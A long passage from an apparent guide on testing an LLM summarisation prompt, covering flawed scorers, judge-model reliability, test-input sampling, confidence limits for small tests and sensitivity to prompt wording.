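Sun and Miceli-Barone acknowledge that their question-mark check can pass failed translations. A high pass rate alongside a BLEU score below 10 revealed that the base Llama 2 models had repeated the English questions instead of translating them. Each measure had missed a failure that the other caught, which is a good reason to run several crude checks and read the outputs where they disagree. In a summarization task, a final question mark can be a sign of failure, because the output may be continuing the message, although none of the three wrong-task outputs here ends in one.

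### When the scorer is at fault

A check can also report failures that never happened. Karmakar and Chatterjee's *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) audited 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five wordings of the prompt for each task. In the most striking result, five instruction-tuned models averaged 79.6 per cent accuracy with four of the wordings on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions. The fifth wording asked the model to think step by step and put the letter of its answer on the last line, and accuracy apparently fell to 14.2 per cent. All five models scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

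The models were still mostly choosing the right answers, but the scoring program looked for the answer letter at the start of the output, and these outputs began with words such as "Let" or "First". Karmakar and Chatterjee rescored the same outputs with a program that searched for phrases such as "Final answer", which recovered 93.8 per cent of the lost accuracy on average. They also tried adding "Final answer:" to the end of each output and making the model produce a single letter, which recovered 102.7 per cent, slightly more than had been lost.

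The improved search recovered only 76.4 per cent of Qwen-2.5-7B's loss, compared with 99.9 per cent for the second repair. The model sometimes repeated a letter over and over, and the search could pick up an early repetition instead of the intended answer.

The supplier could easily make the same mistake. If someone changes the prompt so that every output starts with "Summary:", a program that accepts only "No summary available." will mark every correct response to a blank email as wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend publishing the scoring rule with the prompt and keeping the full outputs, so that anyone can rescore them later. Anthropic says that when a capable model fails a test on every attempt, the test is usually broken. It suggests writing a reference output that should pass and running it through the scorer. It makes sense to also run one that should fail.

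### Yes-or-no questions for a judge model

A judge model can distinguish a summary from an answer of the same length, which a word count can't. The supplier could give the judge the message, the output and the task statement, then ask it three separate questions: whether the output reports what the sender wrote, whether it answers a question the sender asked, and whether it adds anything in the sender's voice.

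Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *IF-RewardBench* that asking about each requirement separately works better than asking for a general verdict. They collected responses to 842 instructions, and human annotators or test scripts determined which requirements each response met. Judge models then ranked the responses, either by checking each requirement and counting the passes or by comparing whole responses in pairs. For GPT-5-mini, the correlation with the correct ranking was 0.519 with the checklist and 0.456 with pairwise comparison. For GLM-4.6, an open model, the correlations were 0.422 and 0.270.

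The judges were much better at recognising when a response met a requirement than when it violated one. Wen and colleagues measured both with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a judge finds most cases of a given kind and is usually right when it reports one. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, scored 0.909 for requirements met and 0.681 for violations. People scored 0.923 and 0.744.

The gap arises partly because responses met about three-quarters of the requirements. A judge that always answered "met" would therefore score roughly 0.85 for compliance and zero for violations. Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.848 and 0.282, so its high compliance score is very weak evidence that it can judge well. The supplier needs the judge to find violations, and should measure that separately. Finding them may be easier here than in the benchmark, where judges fell furthest behind people on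 requirements about style and social situation, because whether a text answers a customer's question is more clear-cut.

A judge's own prompt also needs testing. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for each judge on 402 responses that people had labelled, about one in seven of them inaccurate. GPT-4o passed 98 per cent of the inaccurate responses with one prompt and 32 per cent with another. The first prompt still had the higher overall accuracy, 83.7 per cent against 80.5, because a judge that passes nearly everything is usually right when most responses are accurate. Jacovi and colleagues chose their prompts by averaging the F1 scores for the two kinds of response, which penalises a judge that passes nearly everything.

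A judge model also reads the customer's message, so it could start answering the customer instead of scoring the output. A program can catch most of these cases by rejecting any verdict other than "yes" or "no".

### How far judge models agree with people

Raw agreement between a judge and a person can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 95 per cent of summaries are acceptable, a judge that passes everything agrees with a careful human reader 95 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

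$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of the two uses each verdict. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

When the criteria are clear, recent judge models' judgements come close to people's. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol and human annotators sorted answers into three categories and agreed on 90 to 93 per cent of them (kappa 0.82 to 0.88). In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge model and human annotators judged whether responses broke a rule. The model agreed with the annotators 86.7 per cent of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with one another 88.9 per cent of the time (kappa 0.76).

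Agreement is lower on which of two summaries is better. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that judges matched the majority human preference in 71.5 to 84.2 per cent of such comparisons. Explicit criteria help somewhat. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a study of a company's internal requests, adding them raised kappa for summary comparisons from 0.61 to 0.68. This pattern suits two-stage scoring, because a judge can do most of the first stage while people check the second more closely.

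The largest recent study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), is less encouraging. It collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judge models. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired responses, a judge with 85 per cent raw agreement had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. Chance alone doesn't explain the drop, since 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 with two equally common verdicts. The raw figure left out pairs that people had called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The change in rankings between benchmarks is harder to dismiss. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels concern correctness, so a judge's record on one kind of task is a poor guide to its performance on another.

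A judge model can also be consistent but wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 responses three times each. Llama-3-8B gave 97.3 per cent of them the same score all three times, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with people's and were on average 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. Using several judges may not solve the problem. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three judge models agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but their scores did not match the human ones.

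The supplier therefore has to compare the judge with people on its own outputs, usually a random selection of them. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead picks a set on which the judge agrees with other models about as much as it does overall, which reduced the number of human labels needed by about a third. For the supplier, including plenty of known wrong-task outputs is probably more important, because a random selection may contain hardly any.

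With those labels, the supplier can correct the judge's count. If the judge catches a share $s$ of wrong-task outputs and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the others, and the true rate is $F$, the share it flags is

$$q = sF + a(1-F), \qquad \text{so} \qquad F = \frac{q-a}{s-a}.$$

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 outputs perform the wrong task, and that the judge catches 70 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It flags about 40 outputs, 21 of them real failures and 19 false alarms, and misses 9 failures. The total flagged is not far from the actual 30, but someone who acted on the flags without reading the outputs would be wrong about half the time.

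### Criteria that change as people read

Reviewing outputs by hand is slow, but people notice kinds of failure that nobody thought to check for. They also revise their idea of a good output as they go. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* They asked nine practitioners to develop checks for a prompt that extracted the names of well-known people and organisations from tweets. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad, and selects checks that match those marks.

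Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Another noticed that some outputs had "Nike" in place of the hashtag #Nike and had to reconsider whether that was allowed. Several went back and changed earlier marks. One participant, who had let the tool suggest criteria first, said that everyone should have to review at least 20 examples before choosing criteria.

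Participants found it hard to judge by eye whether an output kept to a word limit, which a program can check perfectly. They generally preferred code for checking counts, formats and required phrases, and judge models for criteria that were hard to express in code.

The study involved nine people, one main task and sessions of up to 40 minutes, so it can't show whether criteria settle with more time. Shankar and colleagues suspect that they don't, because participants were adapting their criteria to what the model produced. This adaptation could also raise a prompt's score without any improvement in its outputs, since someone who has read thirty slightly vague summaries may start to accept vagueness.

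The supplier can make useful changes to the rules without lowering the standard. Before the main test, two employees read a first batch and revise the task statement. For example, they might find that a forwarded thread has several senders, so the statement has to specify whose request to report. After that, anyone who changes a rule records the reason, rescores the earlier outputs under the new rule and checks that the judge model's questions still match it. If a change makes many old failures pass, the model's repeated production of those failures is not a sufficient reason for it.

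## Which inputs to test, and how many

The supplier now has written rules for scoring a summary, but still has to choose which messages to score. A failure rate applies only to the population of inputs it was measured on, so the supplier must define that population. It could be every message that reaches the firm or only those in the sales mailbox, and it might exclude newsletters, automatic replies and blank emails. The same prompt might fail on 1 per cent of the sales mailbox and 10 per cent of the general one, and both figures would be correct.

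Most of the messages the prompt will have to handle haven't arrived yet. Recent messages can stand in for them in testing as long as the mix stays roughly the same. The mix would change if the firm added a contact form to its website or complaints doubled after Christmas.

The simplest fair way to choose test inputs is to take a random sample. Someone numbers all the messages from the past four weeks and has a program pick a hundred of the numbers at random. The first hundred messages on a Monday are not a random sample and may be mostly weekend orders.

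### Why the prompt's author should not choose the inputs

The employee who wrote the prompt had certain messages in mind and is likely to think of the same ones when testing it. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023) observes that testers tend to explore ideas close to the ones they started with, and presents a test-planning tool called Weaver. Weaver uses a language model to generate concepts related to the topic and recommends a varied selection, so that testers see some they would not have thought of.

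A prompt author who makes up test messages may make them too tidy, with full sentences, one sender and one subject. In interviews for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), practitioners said that colleagues and early users kept bringing them cases nobody had anticipated during design. The practitioners' test collections were often just a list of examples in a shared document.

### Where to get test inputs

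Logs of real use are the best source for estimating a failure rate, because they come from the population itself. They can still mislead if someone removes the cases that are hard to score. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* describes a test set sampled from a company's own traffic, made up of requests in which a model can call other software. The team dropped about 28 per cent of the sampled cases, either because annotators could not agree on the acceptable answers or because the right response was free text that the scoring program could not check. This made the scores more trustworthy, but they apply to a narrower population. If the supplier dropped every message that two employees would summarise differently, it would probably lose many of the long threads and half-finished emails on which the model is most likely to fail.

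Before a system goes live there may be no logs, but other people can supply inputs. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) did this for a university chatbot that finds the right web page or document for a student's question. They asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies and got 322 different questions from 89 people. They also had Google's Gemini Notebook generate 1,851 questions from the university's documents.

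The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, and the students' questions averaged 6.8. A typical generated question asked what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, whereas students wrote things like "Timetable?". Class schedules accounted for 27 per cent of the students' questions and 8.3 per cent of the generated ones. Nearly half of the students' questions had no single page that answered them, which never happens when a program writes each question from a page.

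The chatbot put the right page among its first five results for 82 to 90 per cent of the generated questions, depending on the search method, but for only 53 to 55 per cent of the students' questions that had a matching page. More generated questions would not have closed the gap. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random subsets of 165 generated questions, to match the number of student questions they could score, and the search method that did best on generated questions scored at least 82 per cent on every subset. That method was the slowest, and it did no better than the others on the students' questions. The students were recalling their questions for a survey, so even these may differ from what people type into a live system.

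Generated inputs can also lead to the opposite error. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared 1,000 queries from the logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia with three generated sets of the same size, to measure how often a language model has to rework a query before the search finds anything. Over 90 per cent of the generated queries needed this, but only 27.8 per cent of the real ones did. One generated set was misleading even though it consisted of short keyword phrases, which is how real users write. Reworking its queries raised the share with results by 32.9 percentage points, compared with 14.2 points for real queries.

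So generated inputs can make a system look better or worse than it is, and imitating the length and style of real inputs may not fix this. Generated inputs are more useful for finding failures than for estimating how common they are. *PromptPex* (2025) describes a tool that extracts rules about valid inputs and outputs from a prompt and generates tests from them. Across 22 prompts and four models, these tests led to more invalid outputs than tests from a simpler generator. The supplier's one-sentence instruction contains few rules, so a tool like this would probably work better from the five-point task statement.

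### Covering suspect types on purpose

Random sampling is an inefficient way to study rare kinds of input. The alternative is to list the kinds that might cause trouble and test each one. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, brought this practice from software engineering to language models. Their method, CheckList, is a grid. Each row is an ability the task requires, such as understanding negation, and each column is one of three types of test:

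- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city's name with another.
- A directional test makes a change that should affect the output in a known way.

Templates make it easy to fill the grid. A program can turn "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" into hundreds of sentences like "I didn't love the food". Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on systems that classify text as positive or negative. Three commercial services misclassified sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" 90 to 100 per cent of the time. BERT, which had scored 92.7 per cent on a standard test of the same task, failed on 84.8 per cent of them. These systems are now old, but the method still applies. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote more than twice as many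 tests as those without it and found almost three times as many faults.

The supplier's rows would be the suspect types of message, such as long complaints that end in a question. For an invariance test, someone could add a signature and a legal disclaimer to an order and check that the model still summarises it. For a directional test, someone could add "Could you confirm the total?" to the end of the same message and check that the summary mentions the question without answering it. Because the model has already summarised the message without the question, a failure on the directional test must come from the added sentence or from random variation between runs.

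A failure rate from such a grid, like one from the benchmarks of confusing texts, is not the failure rate for the post as a whole.

### What a run of successes rules out

Suppose the supplier draws $n$ messages at random and the model summarises all of them acceptably. If the true failure rate is $F$, the probability of this is

$$(1-F)^n.$$

With five messages, it is 59 per cent if the failure rate is 10 per cent, and 3 per cent if the failure rate is 50 per cent. Five successes are therefore good evidence against a rate of 50 per cent and almost none against a rate of 10 per cent. To find the dividing line, choose the probability below which a clean run would be too unlikely to believe, usually 5 per cent, and solve for $F$:

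$$(1-F)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ successes and no failures.

| Successes, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Rule of three ($3/n$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The last column is an approximation. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-F) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and for small $F$, $\ln(1-F)$ is close to $-F$, so the limit is about $3/n$. This is accurate enough for about 30 or more tests.

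The 45 per cent limit means that if the failure rate were any higher, five successes in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 45 per cent. To work out how probable different failure rates are, you also need a starting belief about them. If someone considered every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely before the test, then after five successes there would be a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 39 per cent.

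Requiring a test with no failures can also reject a prompt that is good enough. It takes 299 successes to bring the limit down to 1 per cent, but a prompt that fails on 0.5 per cent of messages would pass all 299 tests only about 22 per cent of the time. To have a good chance of approving such a prompt, a team has to plan a larger test that allows some failures. With one failure allowed, for example, the same 1 per cent limit requires 473 tests.

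The calculation assumes random draws from the population, so it doesn't apply to five orders that an employee picked from the morning's post. It also assumes that the messages are independent, meaning that once you know the overall rate, the result for one message doesn't help you predict the result for another. Five emails that the same customer wrote in the same way aren't independent.

The system also has to stay the same. If the employee changes the prompt, model or temperature after the tenth message, the first ten successes came from a different system, and the count starts again.

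Finally, the limit depends on how accurately the outputs are scored. Suppose a judge model catches only 70 per cent of wrong-task outputs and flags none in 300. The 1 per cent limit then applies only to outputs the judge would flag, and the limit on all wrong-task outputs is $1/0.7$, or about 1.4 per cent.

### Five successes from a mixed post

The supplier's post might look like this, with invented figures. Two of the failure rates come from the earlier example, where a prompt failed on 2.4 per cent of finished texts and 71 per cent of unfinished ones.

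| Kind of message | Share of the post | Failure rate | Failures per 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished reports | 80% | 2.4% | 1.9 |
| Message threads | 15% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Unfinished or question-ending texts | 5% | 71% | 3.6 |
| All messages | 100% | 8.5% | 8.5 |

The overall failure rate is 8.5 per cent, or about one message in twelve. If five messages are drawn at random, the chance that all of them succeed is $0.915^5$, or 64 per cent. The chance falls to 41 per cent for ten messages and about 7 per cent for thirty. Although random sampling is fair here, a sample of five has a 77 per cent chance of containing no text that is unfinished or ends with a question.

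If the employee instead tests five messages of that third kind, the chance that all five succeed is $0.29^5$, or 0.2 per cent. This takes the same amount of work and exposes the problem almost every time, but someone first has to suspect those messages.

The two approaches can be combined. The supplier sorts its logged messages into kinds, draws a random sample of each kind, and weights each kind's failure rate by its share of the post, as in the earlier formula for the overall failure rate. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. If kind $k$ has share $w_k$ and failure rate $f_k$, and the supplier tests $n_k$ messages of that kind, the standard error of the result, the typical size of its random error, is

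$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{w_k^2\, f_k(1-f_k)}{n_k}}.$$

Suppose the supplier tests 40 finished reports, 30 threads and 30 of the third kind, and finds 1, 6 and 21 failures respectively. The overall rate of 28 per cent in these tests would greatly overestimate the failure rate for the post. Weighting each kind's failure rate by its share of the post gives $0.8 \times 2.5 + 0.15 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 70$, which again comes to 8.5 per cent. The standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a simple random sample of 100.

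That gain is modest, and the supplier benefits more from learning how often the prompt fails on each kind of message. A simple random sample of 100 would contain about five messages of the third kind, too few to distinguish a failure rate of 50 per cent from one of 90. If only the overall rate mattered, the best split would be about 60, 29 and 11, because the finished reports are so numerous that a small error in their failure rate has a large effect on the overall estimate.

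Each kind's share of the emails has to come from a count of real messages. Sorting 500 logged emails by kind takes an afternoon and doesn't require running the model. If the third kind made up 10 per cent of the emails instead of 5, and finished reports made up 75 per cent, the overall failure rate would be 11.9 per cent.

### Running the same message again

Since outputs vary between runs, the supplier could also test each message several times. How much this helps depends on why the model fails. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of variation. If $x$ is the average score on a given question and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score between runs on that question, then the average over $n$ questions with $K$ runs each has variance

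$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right).$$

More runs shrink only the second term.

The threads' failure rate of 20 per cent could mean that every thread fails on one run in five, or that one thread in five fails on every run and the rest never fail. If the supplier tests five threads 20 times each, the standard error is 4 percentage points in the first case but 18 in the second, no better than testing five threads once. Testing 100 different threads once each gives a standard error of 4 points in both cases. With a fixed budget, it is therefore better to test new threads than to repeat old ones, unless suitable threads are scarce or someone needs to know whether a particular failure was due to chance.

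Miller warns against treating repeated runs of the same question as separate questions. He also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variation, because this changes the behaviour under test and can make the estimate less precise. The test should use the same temperature as the live system.

### Messages that resemble one another

A hundred messages can also contain much less information than their number suggests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made from templates, many of which differ only in details such as names and numbers. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered the problems. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates and recorded how much the model's score varied between draws.

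| How the 100 problems were made up | Standard deviation of the score | How often the usual 95% interval held the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 points | 51% |

The standard way to plan for this is the design effect. If each source supplies $m$ inputs and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same source, the variance grows by a factor of

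$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74 for the maths templates. With ten problems per template, the factor is 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The effect can be much smaller in real data. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, $\rho$ was about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

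Nobody knows $\rho$ for the supplier's post. For messages generated from one template, it is probably closer to the value for the maths problems, and for messages from one customer it may be closer to the value for the programming tasks. The safest sample has at most one message from each thread and only a few from each sender. In the worst case, 30 successes on messages from three customers count as only three observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 63 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent.

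### Error bars for small tests

Most real tests produce some failures, and then the supplier needs a range for the failure rate. Miller recommends the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ outputs is acceptable, the 95 per cent interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

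When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, Miller corrects the standard error for correlation within groups. On DROP, a reading test, the corrected standard error was three times as large as the uncorrected one.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that the formula fails on small tests. When every output is acceptable, $\hat p$ is 1 and the interval has no width at all, as if five good summaries had proved the prompt perfect. They recommend either the Wilson interval, an adjusted version of the formula, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. A third method, the exact or Clopper–Pearson interval, is safe but wider than necessary. These are the highest failure rates that each 95 per cent interval allows after a clean run:

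| Method | 5 successes out of 5 | 30 out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% | 0% |
| Wilson | 43% | 11.4% |
| Bayesian | 46% | 11.2% |
| Exact | 52% | 11.6% |

The exact figures are higher than the 45 and 9.5 per cent in the earlier table because these intervals are two-sided, with half of the 5 per cent at each end.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 tests with between 3 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent interval contained the true success rate 92.5 per cent of the time, a fairly small shortfall. But the simulation covered all success rates equally, and the interval's formula is least accurate when the rate is high, as it should be for a prompt that someone is about to approve. If the true failure rate is 2 per cent, about 13 per cent of 100-message tests will contain no failures, and the formula will then give an interval of zero width.

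The disagreement is narrower than the title suggests. Miller assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula works in that case. With 25 failures in 300 tests, the formula gives a range of 5.2 to 11.5 per cent and the Wilson method gives 5.7 to 12.0. Bowyer and colleagues reply that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests, so nobody needs to decide when a test is large enough. That seems right for the supplier, whose tests will often be small and produce few failures.

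In the simulations, Miller's correction for groups of related messages also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the groups did well. Qiu found that a method that resamples whole groups worked with 50 templates, but its intervals never contained the true score when all 40 programming tasks came from a single project. No formula can correct for this, because a sample from one source has no information about how sources differ.

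### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even if the supplier gets 300 successes out of 300, the failure rate could still be 1 per cent, or 200 bad summaries in a year with 20,000 messages. Testing until such failures appear may be too expensive, but there is some evidence that a small test can predict them.

The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a prompt can come close to failing. For each test query, the researchers estimated the probability $p$ that the model's output would show an unwanted behaviour, even if the output they happened to get did not. They converted each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and looked at the ten highest. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then in the upper tail, approximately,

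$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\psi_n + b.$$

They fitted this line to the ten scores and extended it to estimate the worst query among many thousands.

The main experiments used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 queries, the method forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and it was too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 per cent of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that accurate can still distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand.

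The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, so it can't correct for an employee who tests the prompt only on orders. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, which they mention as a limitation.

Cost is another obstacle. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model. A wrong-task output can take many forms, so the supplier would instead have to run each message perhaps a hundred times and have a judge model score the results. This would waste money on a prompt that fails on one message in twelve, but it could be worthwhile for one that has just passed 300 tests. If the model did the wrong task on 20 of 100 further runs of a message, the supplier would know that passing all 300 had been partly luck.

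### Can a few well-chosen items replace a large test?

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, estimated models' scores on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, from just 100 of them. Their average error was about 2 percentage points. This looks like a way around the table of upper limits, but it relies on extra information. The researchers already had results for many earlier models on every question. From these they estimated a difficulty $\beta_i$ for each question and a set of abilities $\alpha_i$ that it calls on, with the probability that a model with abilities $\theta$ answers correctly given by

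$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i^{\top}\theta + \beta_i)}.$$

They then grouped similar questions, tested new models on one question from each group, and used the equation to predict the rest.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of this kind on 19 benchmarks, using 50 questions per model. In one experiment, the new models were chosen at random. In the other, they were the strongest models, and the methods were given full results only for the weaker half. The table gives average errors in percentage points for four of the methods.

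| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger than earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| The tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample, with a prediction learned from earlier models | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Random sample, with a correction that stays accurate for unfamiliar models | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The more elaborate methods do well when a new model resembles the old ones, but most of them do worse than a plain average when it doesn't. The method in the last row was the only one to beat the plain average in both experiments, and its advantage for stronger models was small.

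*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison covering 70 benchmarks, also found little benefit from careful selection. On the 44 text benchmarks, random subsets had an average error of 3.5 points, compared with 3.7 for tinyBenchmarks. But scores on a random subset are occasionally far off. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so a subset that happens to be easy is easy for nearly all of them, and testing more models on it does not reveal the error. To avoid such subsets, Ling and colleagues generate many random ones, run a few cheap models on a larger pool of questions, and keep the subset on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the pool. This reduced the average error to 2.9 points.

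None of this gives the supplier a shortcut, because it has no earlier results on thousands of scored messages to show which ones are informative. The errors are also too large for the supplier's purpose. An error of 2 points hardly matters when comparing models that score 60 and 70 per cent, but it could be as large as the whole failure rate the supplier is trying to rule out. The finding about unlucky subsets does apply, because a random sample with few difficult messages will make every prompt tested on it seem more reliable than it is.

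### When five inputs are enough

Small tests are much better for showing that a prompt is unreliable than for showing that it is reliable. If a prompt fails on 30 per cent of messages, a random sample of five has an 83 per cent chance of including at least one failure, and a sample of ten has a 97 per cent chance.

Reading a few outputs closely can also be more informative than a large automatic test with a poor measure. In the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, 13 of the 19 practitioners had tried standard automatic metrics on their products and often found them "bordering on useless".

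A sensible first step is to try the prompt on five random messages and reject it if two or three fail. If all five succeed, the next step is to test a handful of messages of each suspect type, because a few are enough to expose a failure rate as high as 71 per cent. Only a prompt that passes both tests needs a large random sample, whose size depends on how many bad summaries the firm can tolerate. Supporting a limit of 10 per cent takes 29 successes without a failure, 5 per cent takes 59, and 1 per cent takes 299. If staff read every message in full anyway and use the summary only to sort their post, 29 may be enough.

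## Testing other wordings and keeping tuning apart from testing

A prompt that passes a test on a random sample can still do worse later. The good result may depend on a detail of the wording and disappear when somebody tidies the prompt. Or the prompt may be the best of twenty that an employee tried on the same messages, in which case part of its score is luck.

### Example order and layout in older models

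In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) put four labelled film reviews into a prompt as in-context examples and tried all 24 orders on versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave accuracy above 85 per cent on new reviews, while others left a model doing about as well as guessing, usually because it gave nearly every review the same label.

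A good order for one model could be a bad one for another. One order scored 88.7 per cent with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6 per cent with the next largest. The largest GPT-3 model was steady on film reviews but not on every task, and adding more examples did not reliably help. *Order Matters* (2025), a later study comparing the choice of examples with their order, also finds that order matters and that it is hard to identify orders that work everywhere.

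In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of few-shot prompts, including colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and numbering style. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 classification tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. They also tested GPT-3.5 with 320 layouts and found a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

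No layout was good in general. A layout that beat another on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model also beat it on the 13-billion model only 57 per cent of the time. Improving a layout step by step was also unreliable. When the researchers made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what would happen if the three layouts' accuracies were in random order.

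Layout also seemed to affect whether the models did the task at all. When the researchers scored the text the models wrote, the median gap rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy was closely related to how often the output began with any valid answer, right or wrong.

### Scoring over many wordings

One remedy for a score that depends on a single wording is to test many wordings. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, removed the faulty paraphrases by hand, and kept roughly 200 for each task. They added 14 tasks with human-written paraphrases and tested 20 models on about 6.5 million cases in total. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered one model's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised a larger model's accuracy by 46, though both models were from the same family.

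They propose different summary scores for different purposes. If $\varepsilon(i)$ is a model's accuracy with wording $i$, and $I$ is the set of wordings, two of these are

$$\text{AvgP} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\varepsilon(i), \qquad \text{MaxP} = \max_{i \in I}\varepsilon(i).$$

The average score across wordings suits a company that releases a model and can't control how people phrase their requests, while the maximum suits a team that builds a product around one instruction and can choose the best wording. The two scores can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, two models scored 74 per cent with their best wordings but averaged 17 and 15 per cent.

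The best score among many wordings is partly luck, because the researchers tested each wording on only 100 cases. If 200 wordings all had a true accuracy of 17 per cent and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 27 per cent. Luck can't explain a score of 74 per cent, but it could easily explain a lead of a few points. For this reason, Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen wording on new cases.

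### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 wordings each. Where a conventional scoring method existed, they used it and then rescored the outputs with a judge model that checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

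With conventional scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, ranged from 25 to 90 per cent on ARC-Challenge depending on the wording of the prompt. The standard deviation across wordings was 28 points with conventional scoring and half a point with the judge model. On maths problems, where the conventional program could recognise equivalent answers, the two methods gave similar results. The 2026 audit of small models found the same kind of fault.

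In one example from Sclar and colleagues, which of two prompt layouts was better depended on how they scored the answers. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4 to 83 per cent when they took the valid label with the highest probability as the model's answer. The same change lowered accuracy from 61 to 33 per cent when they checked the start of the text the model wrote.

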